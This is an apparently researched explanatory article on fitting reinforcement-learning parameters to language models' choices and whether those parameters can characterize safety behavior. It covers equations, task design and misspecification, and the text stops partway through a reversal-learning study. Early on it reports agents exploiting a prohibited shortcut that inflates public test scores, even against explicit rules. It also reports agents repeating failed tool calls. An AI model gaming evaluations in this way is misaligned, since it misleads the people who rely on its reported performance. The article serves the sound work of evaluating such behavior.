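# Can fitted reinforcement learning parameters reliably characterize language model safety behavior?

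## What it means to fit a learning model to a language model's choices

In psychology, a reinforcement learning model is a short set of equations describing how an individual's choices change with the rewards and penalties that follow them. Psychologists have long fitted such models to the choices of people and animals, and in the past few years researchers have begun fitting them to those of large language models. The language model makes the same kind of choice many times in one conversation and sees an outcome after each one. The researcher then searches for the parameter values that make the equations best predict the recorded choices. Researchers often use these values (a learning rate, a tendency to repeat, a measure of randomness) to describe the language model itself. It is much less clear whether the values can support a claim about its safety, for instance that it fails to learn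 from penalties or repeats a harmful action out of habit.

Such a claim would be useful because the frequency of a bad behavior does not identify its cause. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks whose data contained an optional shortcut that, when exploited, raised the public test score but wrecked performance on hidden data. With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.4 exploited the shortcut in 62.2% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 66.1%, a difference well inside the margin of error. When the prompt included a rule against such shortcuts, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 37.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's only to 58.3%, a gap that could not have been predicted from their rates without the rule.

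Suppose an agent keeps taking a prohibited shortcut. Penalties may barely affect its later choices, it may repeat whatever it did last, or its choices may be close to random. Clearer penalties might help in the first case but would probably not help in the second. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely six small language models were to repeat a tool call after the transcript recorded that it had failed. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The presence of the call's text in the context accounted for 83% of this effect, and the error message contributed little in either direction. An instruction not to repeat the call did nothing, while replacing the call's text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to the agents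 people deploy. Random failures need a different remedy. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits error into a systematic part and an inconsistent part, and observes that failures that look random often disappear when another sample is drawn.

A fitted learning model is attractive here because it has a separate parameter for each of these causes.

### The task and the two equations

In the simplest suitable task, the agent chooses on every trial between an approved action and a shortcut that the instructions prohibit. It then receives a numerical outcome r, which is 1 for a reward, 0 for nothing, and perhaps a negative number for a penalty. A program adds the choice and its outcome to the conversation and prompts the agent for the next choice. A run is one fresh conversation with a fixed number of choices, and a trajectory is the ordered record of the run's choices and outcomes.

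This is a bandit task with a prohibition added. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) uses an ordinary bandit task, in which the prompt lists every earlier trip to Planet X or Planet Y with the gold coins found there, and the language model answers with a single letter. The shortcut version is only an illustration. Published fits to language models come mainly from bandit, gambling and social-dilemma tasks, in which no action breaks a safety rule.

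The learning model keeps a running estimate, Q, of what each action is worth. After each outcome it changes the estimate for the action just taken:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The prediction error, r − Q, is the difference between the outcome and the estimate. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. The estimate never moves if α is 0 and equals the latest outcome if α is 1. The estimate for the other action does not change.

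A second equation turns the estimates into choice probabilities. It gives the log-odds of the shortcut, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the approved action:

log-odds of the shortcut = β(Q_shortcut − Q_approved) + φ, if the agent took the shortcut last

log-odds of the shortcut = β(Q_shortcut − Q_approved) − φ, if it took the approved action last

The φ term is absent on the first trial because there is no previous choice. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), so log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly choices follow the difference in estimated value. Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, describe it as the slope of an S-shaped curve. A large β turns a small difference in value into a near-certain choice,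 and at β = 0 the values have no influence. Without the φ term, the choice rule is the two-option case of softmax, the standard rule in the field. A positive perseveration weight φ makes the model more likely to repeat its previous choice, whatever the outcome, and a negative φ makes it less likely. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, use a repetition term of the same form for language models playing social dilemmas.

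### One likelihood, worked by hand

For example, an agent with α = 0.3, β = 4 and φ = 0.5 starts with both estimates at 0. It takes the shortcut and gets a reward of 1, then takes it again and gets 0. It then switches to the approved action.

| Trial | Q_shortcut before the choice | Log-odds of the shortcut | Probability of the shortcut | What the agent did | Probability of what it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
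| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | shortcut, outcome 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.3(1 − 0) = 0.3 | 4 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.7 | 0.846 | shortcut, outcome 0 | 0.846 |
| 3 | 0.3 + 0.3(0 − 0.3) = 0.21 | 4 × 0.21 + 0.5 = 1.34 | 0.792 | approved action | 0.208 |

Q_approved is 0 throughout because the agent has not yet seen an outcome for that action. The likelihood of the trajectory is the product of the last column, 0.5 × 0.846 × 0.208, or about 0.088. This is the probability that a learning model with these parameter values assigns to these three choices, given the outcomes.

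Fitting means trying other parameter values and keeping those that make this number largest over the whole trajectory. The starting guess fits worse than a coin flip (β = 0, φ = 0), which assigns the same choices a likelihood of 0.125. Setting α = 1, β = 20 and φ = −10 raises the likelihood to just under 0.5, and no setting can exceed 0.5 because the first choice has probability 0.5 under all of them. Taken literally, these values describe an agent that remembers only the latest outcome and strongly avoids repeating its previous choice. Three choices are too few to support that description, and α = 0.5, β = 80 and φ = −30 give the same likelihood with half the learning rate.

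Real trajectories are longer than the one in the example. Wang and colleagues recorded 100 choices per run and 200 runs per condition. Over 100 choices, even a model that gives each choice a probability of 0.5 has a likelihood of only about 10⁻³⁰. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which gives the same best-fitting values. In the example, the log-likelihood is about −2.43. Many papers report it with the sign reversed, so that smaller numbers mean a better fit.

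### Two misleading names

Both α and β share a name with a setting that language-model engineers use for something else.

The learning rate α describes how fast the agent's choices shift as outcomes accumulate in the conversation, a process called in-context learning. In training, by contrast, the learning rate is the size of the steps by which an algorithm changes the language model's weights, which stay fixed during a run. A new conversation doesn't include the earlier outcomes, so the estimates return to their starting values.

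The two temperatures are easier to confuse because they are related. The fitted softmax temperature is 1/β. The sampling temperature, T, is set by the user, and the software divides the language model's score for each possible next token by T before drawing one at random. If the agent answers with a single token, the log-odds of the shortcut are the difference between two scores, divided by T. If we assume, for illustration, that the difference in scores is always k times the difference in estimated value, then β = k/T. Only k is a property of the language model, and it measures how strongly the outcomes in the conversation affect the scores. Halving T doubles β without any change in the language model. If the agent writes out its reasoning before answering, T affects every token of that reasoning, and β = k/T no longer holds.

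At T = 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so if the equations described the agent exactly, the fitted β would have no upper limit. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, ran four language models at T = 0 and still obtained finite values. With outcomes rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average β was about 20 while the agents received feedback and about 11 in a later test without it. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this, because T = 0 is meant to remove it. The finite β mostly reflects choices that went against the fitted values for reasons outside the equations, since the fit treats whatever the learning model fails to predict as noise.

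Wang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature T from 0 to 2, and the fitted inverse temperature β stayed close to 5 in every condition except one (Gemini-2.5 at T = 2 with one planet clearly better, where it fell to 0.93). Because 5 was the highest value their fit allowed, these results don't establish that β is independent of T. An agent whose β fell from 40 to 20 would have been fitted at 5 both times. They suggest that fitting a richer learning model, such as one with perseveration, may reveal whether the ceiling reflects truly deterministic choice or something missing from the learning model.

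The size of β also depends on the units of reward. If the example had paid 100 coins instead of 1, the same choices would give a β of 0.04 instead of 4. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) moves β into the value update, where it multiplies the reward, and interprets it as sensitivity to reward. When the estimates start at 0, the two versions of the model predict the same choices on every trial. A low β is therefore equally consistent with an agent that hardly responds to rewards and one that responds fully but chooses erratically.

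### From parameters to safety claims

The usual safety reading takes each parameter as the measure of one fault.

Researchers interpret a low learning rate as a failure to learn from penalties. Since an agent could learn readily from good outcomes and poorly from bad ones, they often fit two rates, α+ for outcomes above the current estimate and α− for outcomes below it. The claim about penalties then depends on α−. For example, if the shortcut starts yielding 0 every time, an agent with α− = 0.3 halves its estimate of the shortcut's value after about two more tries, while an agent with α− = 0.03 needs about 23.

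A high φ is interpreted as a tendency to repeat a harmful action out of habit. With β = 4 and φ = 2, an agent that has just taken the shortcut is equally likely to repeat it or switch to the approved action when the approved action's estimated value is 0.5 higher, which is half of a full reward.

Whether a high or low value of a fitted parameter is safe depends on what the task rewards. A low β is interpreted as erratic behavior, or sometimes as indifference to consequences. A high β makes the agent stick closely to whatever has earned the most reward, which is unsafe if that is the shortcut. Similarly, a high learning rate α+ means that one shortcut rewarded by chance can lead the agent to take several more.

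Fitted parameters could help distinguish agents that a simple count of choices would not. Suppose three agents choose between an approved action that always gives a reward of 1 and a shortcut that gives 1 half the time and −1 otherwise. The first agent learns only from gains (α+ = 0.3, α− = 0, β = 4, φ = 0). Its estimates for both actions climb toward 1 and never fall, so it ends up indifferent between them. The second runs on habit alone (β = 0, φ = 2), and the third chooses at random (β = 0, φ = 0). In the long run, all three take the shortcut on half of all trials. The habitual agent can be identified by its streaks, which average more than eight identical choices in a row, compared with two for the random agent. The agent that ignores penalties is harder to identify because its choices late in the run look exactly like the random agent's. Only the early trials, or a change in the rewards,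 could separate those two.

### What the safety reading has to satisfy

The habit of treating fitted parameters as traits comes from psychology. In a learning task, each choice depends on all the outcomes before it, so averaging over trials discards much of the information. Wilson and Collins (2019) explain in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that fitted parameters condense the whole sequence into a few numbers, which researchers use to compare individuals or to measure the effect of a drug or an illness. These uses can easily lead researchers to treat a learning rate as a stable trait of the person. Eckstein and colleagues (2022) tested whether parameters are stable across tasks in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, using data from 291 people who each completed three learning tasks. They found that the parameters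 for decision noise carried over between tasks to some degree, but the learning rates did not.

For a language model, a safety claim based on a parameter has to meet three conditions. First, the data must be sufficient to determine the parameter's value, which was not the case in the three-choice example. Second, the value must be stable enough that new runs, and ideally a reworded task, rank the same language models in roughly the same order. A consistent ranking requires differences between the things ranked, and runs of one language model under one prompt may differ little. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports learning parameters that hardly varied within such groups of runs.

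Finally, the parameter must predict behavior where safety is at stake. This condition is the easiest to forget because the first two can hold without it. For example, φ might be measured precisely in a game about planets and stay the same every month, yet not predict whether the agent reissues a command its operator has forbidden. To be useful, the parameter would also have to predict such behavior better than a simple count of how often the agent misbehaves in a few trial runs.

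### A good fit and the process behind it

None of the three conditions requires the language model to compute Q internally, and a good fit is weak evidence that it does. Abels and colleagues write that their own choice rule "does not imply that the LLM computes action values perfectly" and then picks among the actions at random. A different kind of imperfect reasoning could produce the same pattern of choices.

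Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, shows that a model can predict choices well without reproducing the process behind them. Xie simulated agents with a known rule and trained neural networks to predict their choices. In one condition, the choices depended on learned reward values plus a little random noise. A fine-tuned Llama model predicted them almost as well as the true rule did, with an average error of 0.392 against 0.356, where blind guessing gives 1.386. Xie then replaced each agent's record of rewards with another agent's. The true rule's error rose by 2.067, but Llama's rose by only 0.194. Llama evidently relied little on the reward record and probably used the agents' past choices, which already reflect the rewards. The equations of a learning model are much simpler than Llama, but they too can match choices without matching the process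 that produced them.

A claim about what a language model computes internally needs evidence from its activations. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such evidence in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They found that a value-learning model described the choices of Llama 3 70B better than the alternatives they tried, and that one feature in the network's activations correlated with prediction error at 0.58. When they switched that feature off, Llama did worse at the task and its choices looked less like value learning. This is decent evidence for one language model on simple tasks, and its strength comes almost entirely from the effect of switching the feature off.

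Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three language models that often went in circles on a small navigation task. They trained a linear readout to recover the value of each possible move from the network's hidden states. In 34% to 58% of the situations they examined, the readout ranked the best move first while the agent chose a worse one; the reverse happened in under 2%. This does not prove that the agents "knew" the right move in any strong sense, because a readout can find information that the network never uses. Still, someone who fitted a learning model to those choices alone might well get a low β or a high φ, and would get much the same numbers from an agent whose hidden states contained no useful values. The difference between the two kinds of agent matters in practice, because Luo and colleagues improved their agents' results by adjusting the hidden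 states in directions associated with value, and this method would not work on an agent without such values.

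## Designing the task and collecting the choices

A fitted parameter can reflect only what happened during the runs, so task design largely determines what the fit can reveal. Two published studies illustrate this with tasks that include penalties. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the Iowa Gambling Task, a classic psychology test, to five language models and 120 people. Players draw repeatedly from four decks. Two decks give larger rewards per draw, but their penalties lead to a loss in the long run. The other two give smaller rewards but gain points overall. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents forage along a line of nine locations. Location L gives L² points, but higher-numbered locations are closer to a predator, and an agent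 loses 10 points if attacked.

| Design decision | Li and colleagues | Okada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Choices per run | 80 | 120 alone, then 60 with a partner |
| Runs | 120 per language model | 800 in the main experiment |
| Chances of a loss | fixed for each deck | fixed for each location and predator |
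| History in the prompt | all past choices and outcomes | all past choices and outcomes |
| Answer | reasoning, then a number | a number only |

### Which action is unsafe, and what follows it

No choice in either study breaks a rule. In the predator task, "safety learning" means updating an estimate of the chance of escaping attack at each location. The instructions were to earn as many points as possible, so an agent that went to location 7 was following them. In the gambling task, the decks to avoid are also the ones that lose points, so cautious choices also earn more points. A prohibited shortcut is most worrying when it is rewarded, and an agent that learns quickly in the gambling task might learn just as quickly that the shortcut is rewarded.

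A safety task needs a rule in the instructions and a program that classifies each answer as approved or prohibited, regardless of its outcome. The rule and the penalty then each give the agent a reason to avoid the prohibited shortcut. If the agent takes the approved action from the first trial on, it may be following the rule, and it has learned nothing from penalties.

The penalty schedule also affects how many losses a run contains. A competent agent may try a shortcut only once if every shortcut is penalized, and it may never incur a loss if penalties are rare. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching penalties to all four decks, five in every ten draws for two of them and one in ten for the others. Four of the five language models drew from the good decks in more than 95% of the last ten rounds and still incurred losses from them.

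The numbers used for outcomes can also change behavior. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) offered three language models options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, or of −25, −50 and −75. The gaps are identical, but the agents explored much more when the rewards were negative. The learning equations predict the same for an agent whose estimates start at 0, because a first reward makes the option just tried look better than the untried ones and a first loss makes it look worse. Recoding "reward 1, penalty 0" as "reward 0, penalty −1" could therefore change the choices, and the change might appear as a different α or β if the fit assumed the wrong starting estimates. Li and colleagues found that adding 100 or 200 points to each round's score did not change which deck GPT-4o preferred, but they looked at the last 20 rounds, when starting estimates matter least.

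### The events that each parameter needs

Because α scales the prediction error, it affects choices only when outcomes differ from what the agent expects. If the approved action pays 1 every time, an agent with α = 0.3 estimates its value at 0.97 after ten rewards. From then on, the agent's choices contain almost no information about how fast it learns.

A model with separate learning rates for gains and losses normally uses the same α− for both actions, so a researcher could estimate α− entirely from trials where the approved action gave less reward than expected. That estimate would describe how the agent responds to penalties for the shortcut only if the agent learns equally fast from losses on either action. To test this, the researcher needs many trials in which the agent takes the shortcut, receives a penalty and chooses again.

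Repeated choices help estimate φ only when the estimated values favor switching. In the earlier example, with β = 4 and the shortcut's estimate 0.5 below that of the approved action, an agent with φ = 2 repeated the shortcut half the time. An agent with φ = 0 would repeat it only 12% of the time. If the shortcut's estimate is instead 0.5 higher, the two agents repeat it 98% and 88% of the time, so a repetition hardly distinguishes them. Estimating β requires choices at several gaps in estimated value.

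### Run length, changing rewards and the history

Longer runs help only if the task keeps producing surprising outcomes. When reward probabilities are fixed, most surprises come early. A designer can create more by changing the probabilities partway, for instance by reliably rewarding the shortcut for 40 trials and then penalizing it. An agent that had been taking the shortcut would then incur losses when it expected rewards, which provides the data needed to estimate α−.

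*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a stable task with two options and a changing task with four options whose average rewards drifted. The stable task had 300 runs of ten choices for each language model and prompt, and the changing task had 15 runs of 300 choices. In the stable task, a prompt to think out loud raised the models' fitted preference for options they knew little about, and DeepSeek-V3 ended up above the human level. In the changing task, the same parameter was negative for DeepSeek and Gemini even when they thought out loud. The tasks also differ in length and number of options, so drift may not be the cause of the difference. Still, a parameter fitted in one of these tasks would have been a poor guide to behavior in the other.

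The form of the history can matter as much as its content. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, either left past trials in the conversation as ordinary messages or listed all of them again in every prompt. In one task, GPT-4o mini chose between a sure 0 and a gamble that paid −1 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. It took the gamble on 49% of trials in the conversation format and 33% with the list. In another task, agents in the conversation format always chose whichever option had paid more on the previous trial, as if α were 1. With the list, they did so on 87% or 88% of trials. (Agents in this study also saw what the other option would have paid, so a learning model for these data should update both estimates after every trial.)

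Austin and colleagues condensed the history to the average reward observed for each option. This shortens the prompt, but an agent given only averages cannot distinguish a recent penalty from an old one, and α largely measures how much more the recent one counts.

### An agent that never takes the shortcut

A well-behaved agent may take the approved action on every trial of a safety task. If the trials are independent and the true chance of an unsafe choice is p, the probability of seeing none in 100 trials is (1 − p)^100. This probability is 5% when p is 0.0295, so zero unsafe choices in 100 trials rule out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious formula, which gives an upper limit of 3.1% for zero events in 120 trials.

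Choices within a run are not independent, because each prompt contains the earlier ones. If ten runs of 100 choices contain no unsafe choice, treating all 1,000 as independent gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of unsafe choices. But if each agent continues as it began, there are only ten independent observations, and the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 26%. The second figure may well be closer to the truth, since DeepSeek chose the same planet on at least 80% of trials in 97% of its runs when Wang and colleagues made both planets equally good and sampled at T = 0.

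Neither limit provides any information about learning from penalties. Without any penalties, α− for the shortcut has no effect on the predicted choices, so every value fits equally well. For example, Okada and colleagues tested eight personas, short descriptions of the agent's attitude to risk placed in the prompt, with 50 agents each. Under the two most cautious personas, every agent stayed at location 1 on every trial. The learning model starts from the assumption that location 1 is perfectly safe, so unless a predator attacked there, the prediction error was always 0. The reported learning rate for both groups is 0.000, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.000. The search over candidate values probably returned the lowest of many that fitted equally well, so the narrow interval is not good evidence that cautious agents do not learn.

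A milder form of the problem affects agents that do take risks. In the second half of the solo phase, predators attacked agents with the "risky" persona on 58% of trials and agents with the "averse" persona on 15% (about 35 attacks versus 9). The estimate of how "averse" agents learn from attacks is therefore based on about a quarter as many attacks.

### Raising the temptation

Making the unsafe action more attractive, by raising its reward, softening the rule or telling the agent to be bold, can produce more varied choices, but it can also change the behavior under study. Okada and colleagues dropped the two personas whose choices never varied, and the one they kept as "averse" told the agent to seek the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly. That persona produced usable variation, but most readers would not call maximizing average payoff risk aversion. If an agent takes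 a prohibited shortcut only when the reward is enormous, the fitted α− describes its learning under enormous rewards. If the designer turns the prohibition into a mild preference, the task no longer measures how the agent responds to a prohibition.

A strong persona can also mask the effect being studied. In one of Bose's experiments, a scripted partner asked the agent for a burdensome favor, in some cases after doing the agent a favor first. Whether or not the partner had done so, the agent agreed every time when its prompt described it as agreeable and almost never when its prompt described it as skeptical. A persona strong enough to make an agent take shortcuts might likewise leave penalties with little effect on its choices.

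Another option is to force the first unsafe choice. In a harmless task, Austin and colleagues fixed the agent's first choice, varied its reward between −2 and 2, and recorded how soon the agent switched. A safety version would insert a shortcut and its penalty into the history and record what the agent does next. This supplies losses even for an agent that would never take the shortcut unprompted, but it also shows the agent a record in which it has already broken the rule. Gumaan's experiments with failed tool calls suggest that the inserted text alone could make the agent more likely to repeat the shortcut. To estimate that effect, other runs could insert the same shortcut without a penalty. This seems the most promising of the remedies here, though it still measures how an agent reacts to a choice it did not make.

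### Labels, positions and familiar tasks

The learning equations have no term for preferring a particular label or list position. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) distinguishes a model that keeps choosing the identifier RV even as RV moves down the list from one that keeps choosing the first option whatever its name. To separate these preferences, a designer has to vary labels and positions independently, which takes four arrangements across runs when there are two actions. This balances the average over runs, but each run can still favor one action. Wang and colleagues' agents almost always began with Planet X, and early rewards there reinforced the choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias occurs mostly when two options are close in utility. In a learning task, that would include the first trial, when the estimates are equal.

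Meaningful labels can have larger effects. Austin and colleagues named options "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" and measured regret, the reward an agent forgoes by not always choosing the best option, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the plainest version of the task, Qwen3-32B's regret was 0.00 when the names matched the rewards, 0.79 when the top and bottom names were swapped, and 0.16 when the names were random strings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected, with regret of 0.13 for matched names and 0.27 for swapped ones. A safety task needs some meaningful content, since the agent has to understand that one action is prohibited, but the instructions can attach the prohibition to a random string that is redrawn for each run.

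Agents may also recognize the experiment. Bose reran a famous conformity study in which several scripted participants give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the prompt described a routine group task, but followed it in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models behaved almost the same under both prompts. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that language models could recall the items and scoring rules of well-known psychological questionnaires. Choice tasks differ from questionnaires, but an agent could still remember which decks to avoid.

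Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by turning the decks into treasure chests and changing the payoffs. Their prompt still included a loan of 2,000 points and a hint that some chests were worse than others, both of which appear in the classic instructions. They also ran GPT-4o on 19 variants of the task, with ten sessions each. The variants differed in sampling temperature, scores, setting (economic or medical) and the role the agent was asked to play. GPT-4o preferred the good deck with rarer penalties in every variant. They checked only the choices, not the fitted parameters, so a learning rate could have shifted undetected.

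### Reasoning, invalid answers and refusals

Wang and colleagues collected one-letter answers, but deployed agents usually reason before they act, and reasoning changes the fitted parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' stable task, o3-mini set to reason at length had a lower fitted level of random choice than people. A fitted parameter therefore describes a language model together with an answer format, and a safety claim should rest on choices collected in the format used in deployment.

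Models sometimes give an answer that is not one of the options. Wang and colleagues scored anything other than X or Y as a failure with a reward of 0 and kept those trials in the fit. They attribute Gemini-2.5's low rewards at T = 2 (about 50 per 100 trials, against 74 at T = 0) to an invalid-answer rate of around 2%. That rate can directly explain only about 2 of the 24 lost rewards, so most of the drop must have come from valid choices. Horowitz and Plonsky instead repeated the prompt after an invalid answer and discarded any agent that failed seven times in a row.

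Neither method suits refusals, which may be the most informative answers in a safety task. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups. It refused in 23.8% of trials in one condition, but in only 2.5% and 1.9% when the prompt added a persona. Bose's software at first counted these refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognize their curly apostrophes. Scoring a refusal as the approved action would record a choice the agent did not make, and repeating the prompt until the agent complies would discard the refusal. Leaving refusals out of the fit is more defensible if the researcher reports their rate in each condition, though the remaining choices may then come disproportionately from the least tempting or troubling trials. Okada and colleagues' software accepted only answers in a fixed format, which prevents most invalid answers but also prevents the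 agent from declining.

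## Choosing which learning model to fit

After collecting the trajectories, a researcher has to decide which equations to fit to them. The two equations introduced earlier are one option. A researcher could also leave out φ, split α into α+ and α−, or add a process that neither equation contains. This decision matters because fitting software gives no warning when the model lacks a process that shaped the choices, a problem statisticians call misspecification. The software returns the parameter values that let the model best reproduce the effects of the missing process.

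For safety claims, the most troublesome mistake is confusing habit with a failure to learn from penalties, because either can make an agent repeat an action that was just penalized.

### Habit that looks like unequal learning

Two hypothetical agents both have β = 4 and starting estimates of 0. The habitual agent learns equally from gains and losses (α = 0.3) and tends to repeat its actions (φ = 1). The unequal learner has no habit (φ = 0) but learns far more from gains (α+ = 0.55) than from losses (α− = 0.14). Each agent takes the shortcut and gets a reward of 1, then takes it three more times and gets 0 each time. Each then tries the approved action and also gets 0.

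| What has just happened | Chance that the habitual agent takes the shortcut next | Chance that the unequal learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, reward of 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Shortcut, 0 | 86% | 87% |
| Shortcut, 0 | 83% | 84% |
| Shortcut, 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Approved action, 0 | 36% | 80% |

During the streak, the two agents are almost impossible to tell apart. A researcher who fitted α+ and α− without φ would conclude that the habitual agent hardly learns from losses, although its two rates are equal. The agents differ clearly only after a switch, when habit starts to favor the approved action. A run with few switches therefore contains little evidence about which kind of agent produced it.

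In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) showed that the error can go in either direction. They simulated agents with equal learning rates of 0.5 and a φ of 1.5, then fitted a model with two learning rates and no φ. The estimate of α+ was reliably higher than that of α−. They also simulated agents with unequal rates and no habit, then fitted a model with a single rate and φ. When the true α+ was 0.5 and α− was 0.2, the fit produced a positive φ. When they swapped the two rates, it produced a negative φ, as if the agents avoided repeating themselves. A hybrid model that fitted α+, α− and φ together corrected both errors.

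The form of the habit term also matters, because a habit can build up over many trials and the φ term used so far depends only on the previous one. Sugawara and Katahira represent gradual habits with a choice trace C for each action. After every choice, the trace of the chosen action moves toward 1 and that of the other action moves toward 0, each by a fraction τ of the remaining distance. The habit term in the log-odds becomes φ(C_shortcut − C_approved), and τ = 1 gives the one-trial version. With τ = 0.3, an agent that has taken the shortcut four times and then the approved action once still has a trace difference of +0.23, compared with −1 in the one-trial version. A gradual habit would thus keep favoring the shortcut even after a switch, much as unequal learning does in the last row of the table.

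When Sugawara and Katahira fitted the choices of 143 people with two learning rates and no habit term, the people appeared to learn more from gains than from losses. The asymmetry shrank when they added a one-trial habit and disappeared when they added a gradual one. They got a similar result from an older dataset of 20 people. In another dataset, with 16 people, φ was close to zero and the opposite asymmetry (more learning from losses) remained in every version of the model, so the hybrid model doesn't eliminate every asymmetry.

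Even a genuine asymmetry may not be a fault. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) cite a meta-analysis that found both processes across nine human datasets, and ask which of them helps an agent earn rewards. They simulated agents with random parameters for 200 generations, removing the worst performers each time. In a stable task where the two options gave rewards 25% and 75% of the time, the surviving agents' α+ exceeded their α− by about 0.2 on average. Learning less from losses kept them on the better option through runs of bad luck. When the better option changed 31 times in 160 trials, α− ended up higher than α+. Agents in all nine changing environments evolved a negative φ, a tendency to alternate. A low α− in a stable task may therefore show only that the agent does that task well.

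### What a missing process does to α and β

When the model has a single learning rate, leaving out φ distorts α and β instead. A low α produces streaks because it keeps the value estimates in the same order for many trials. It also keeps them close together, so β has to rise to make the streaks as reliable as the real ones. With a true β of 4 and a true φ of about 2, the estimated learning rate can be half its true value and the estimated β more than double. Two language models that learn equally fast from penalties but differ in habit would appear to differ in learning rate, and the more habitual one would also appear more sensitive to value.

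Leaving out a lapse rate tends to push the fitted β down. A lapse is a choice that doesn't depend on values or history, such as a formatting slip that names the wrong action. Suppose β is 20 and one action's estimated value is 0.5 higher than the other's. The learning model gives the worse action a probability of about 0.00005, so a single lapse lowers the log-likelihood by 10, and the fit will lower β to reduce that penalty. If the learning model allows for random choices on 2% of trials, the same lapse lowers the log-likelihood by only 4.6. For an agent with both a habit and occasional lapses, the fitted β could therefore be too high, too low, or about right by accident.

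### Early comparisons on language models

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reports 50 runs of Claude v1.3 on a task with four pairs of slot machines and 96 choices per run. It compares a model with one learning rate against a model with two, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each extra parameter. With 96 choices, a second learning rate has to raise the log-likelihood by more than about 2.3 to improve the BIC. The model with two rates had a much better BIC, with α+ fitted at 0.87 and α− at 0.10.

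The fitted rates suggest that Claude barely learned from bad outcomes, but a strong habit of repeating choices would have produced the same result. Neither candidate model had a habit term, so the comparison could only show that two learning rates fit better than one.

In one further experiment, Claude also saw what the other machine would have paid, and it appeared to learn more from bad news about that machine than from good news. In another, the prompt attributed some choices to another player, and the asymmetry was absent for those trials. Both results suggest a learning bias toward evidence that the agent chose well, but habit could also explain them. Sugawara and Katahira's habitual agents showed the same false pattern for unchosen options, and a tendency to repeat one's own choices would not apply to someone else's choices. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process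 might explain the learning rates.

Hayes and colleagues compared eight learning models, built from three yes-or-no choices: whether agents judge a reward partly by comparison with the other option's reward, whether they have one learning rate or two, and whether β differs between the learning phase and the later test. They pooled the 30 runs for each combination of language model, task and prompt, and ranked the learning models by BIC. Models with the relative comparison ranked first more often than not in four of the five tasks, and models with two learning rates or two values of β ranked first more often than simpler ones.

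Their choice rule also included a preference for the option listed first. Its average strength was 1.18, so an agent that valued two options equally would pick the first 76% of the time. But the rule had no term for repeating the previous choice. With the standard prompt, the learning rate was 0.48 for outcomes that confirmed the agent's choice and 0.17 for outcomes that went against it, and a tendency to repeat choices could account for some or all of that gap. Hayes and colleagues noticed that their model without relative comparison still reproduced part of the bias that the comparison was meant to explain, probably because unequal learning rates made it repeat earlier choices.

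### A reversal task with two accounts of the same choices

The clearest demonstration for current language models is *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), which tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a task in which the better option keeps changing. The agent chooses between planets E and V and wins or loses 100 coins. In one hidden state, E wins 80% of the time and V 20%. In another these chances are swapped, and in the third both planets win half the time. The state changes once at least 7 of the agent's last 10 choices match a target option, or after 16 trials at the latest. Under the fixed schedule the states follow a set order, and under the random schedule the next state is picked at random, with equal probability, from the other two. Each language model completed 200 runs of 250 trials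 per schedule.

All three language models stayed with a planet more than 93% of the time after a win. After a loss, DeepSeek switched about 4% of the time, and the other two switched between 21% and 24% of the time. People in a comparison dataset switched 50% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then fitted two learning models to these choices, both with separate learning rates for gains and losses. The *chosen-only* model updates only the estimate for the planet the agent visited. The *both-options* model also updates the estimate for the other planet, as if it had given the opposite result, at a fraction κ of the usual rate. After a win on E, for example, the estimate for V moves toward −1.

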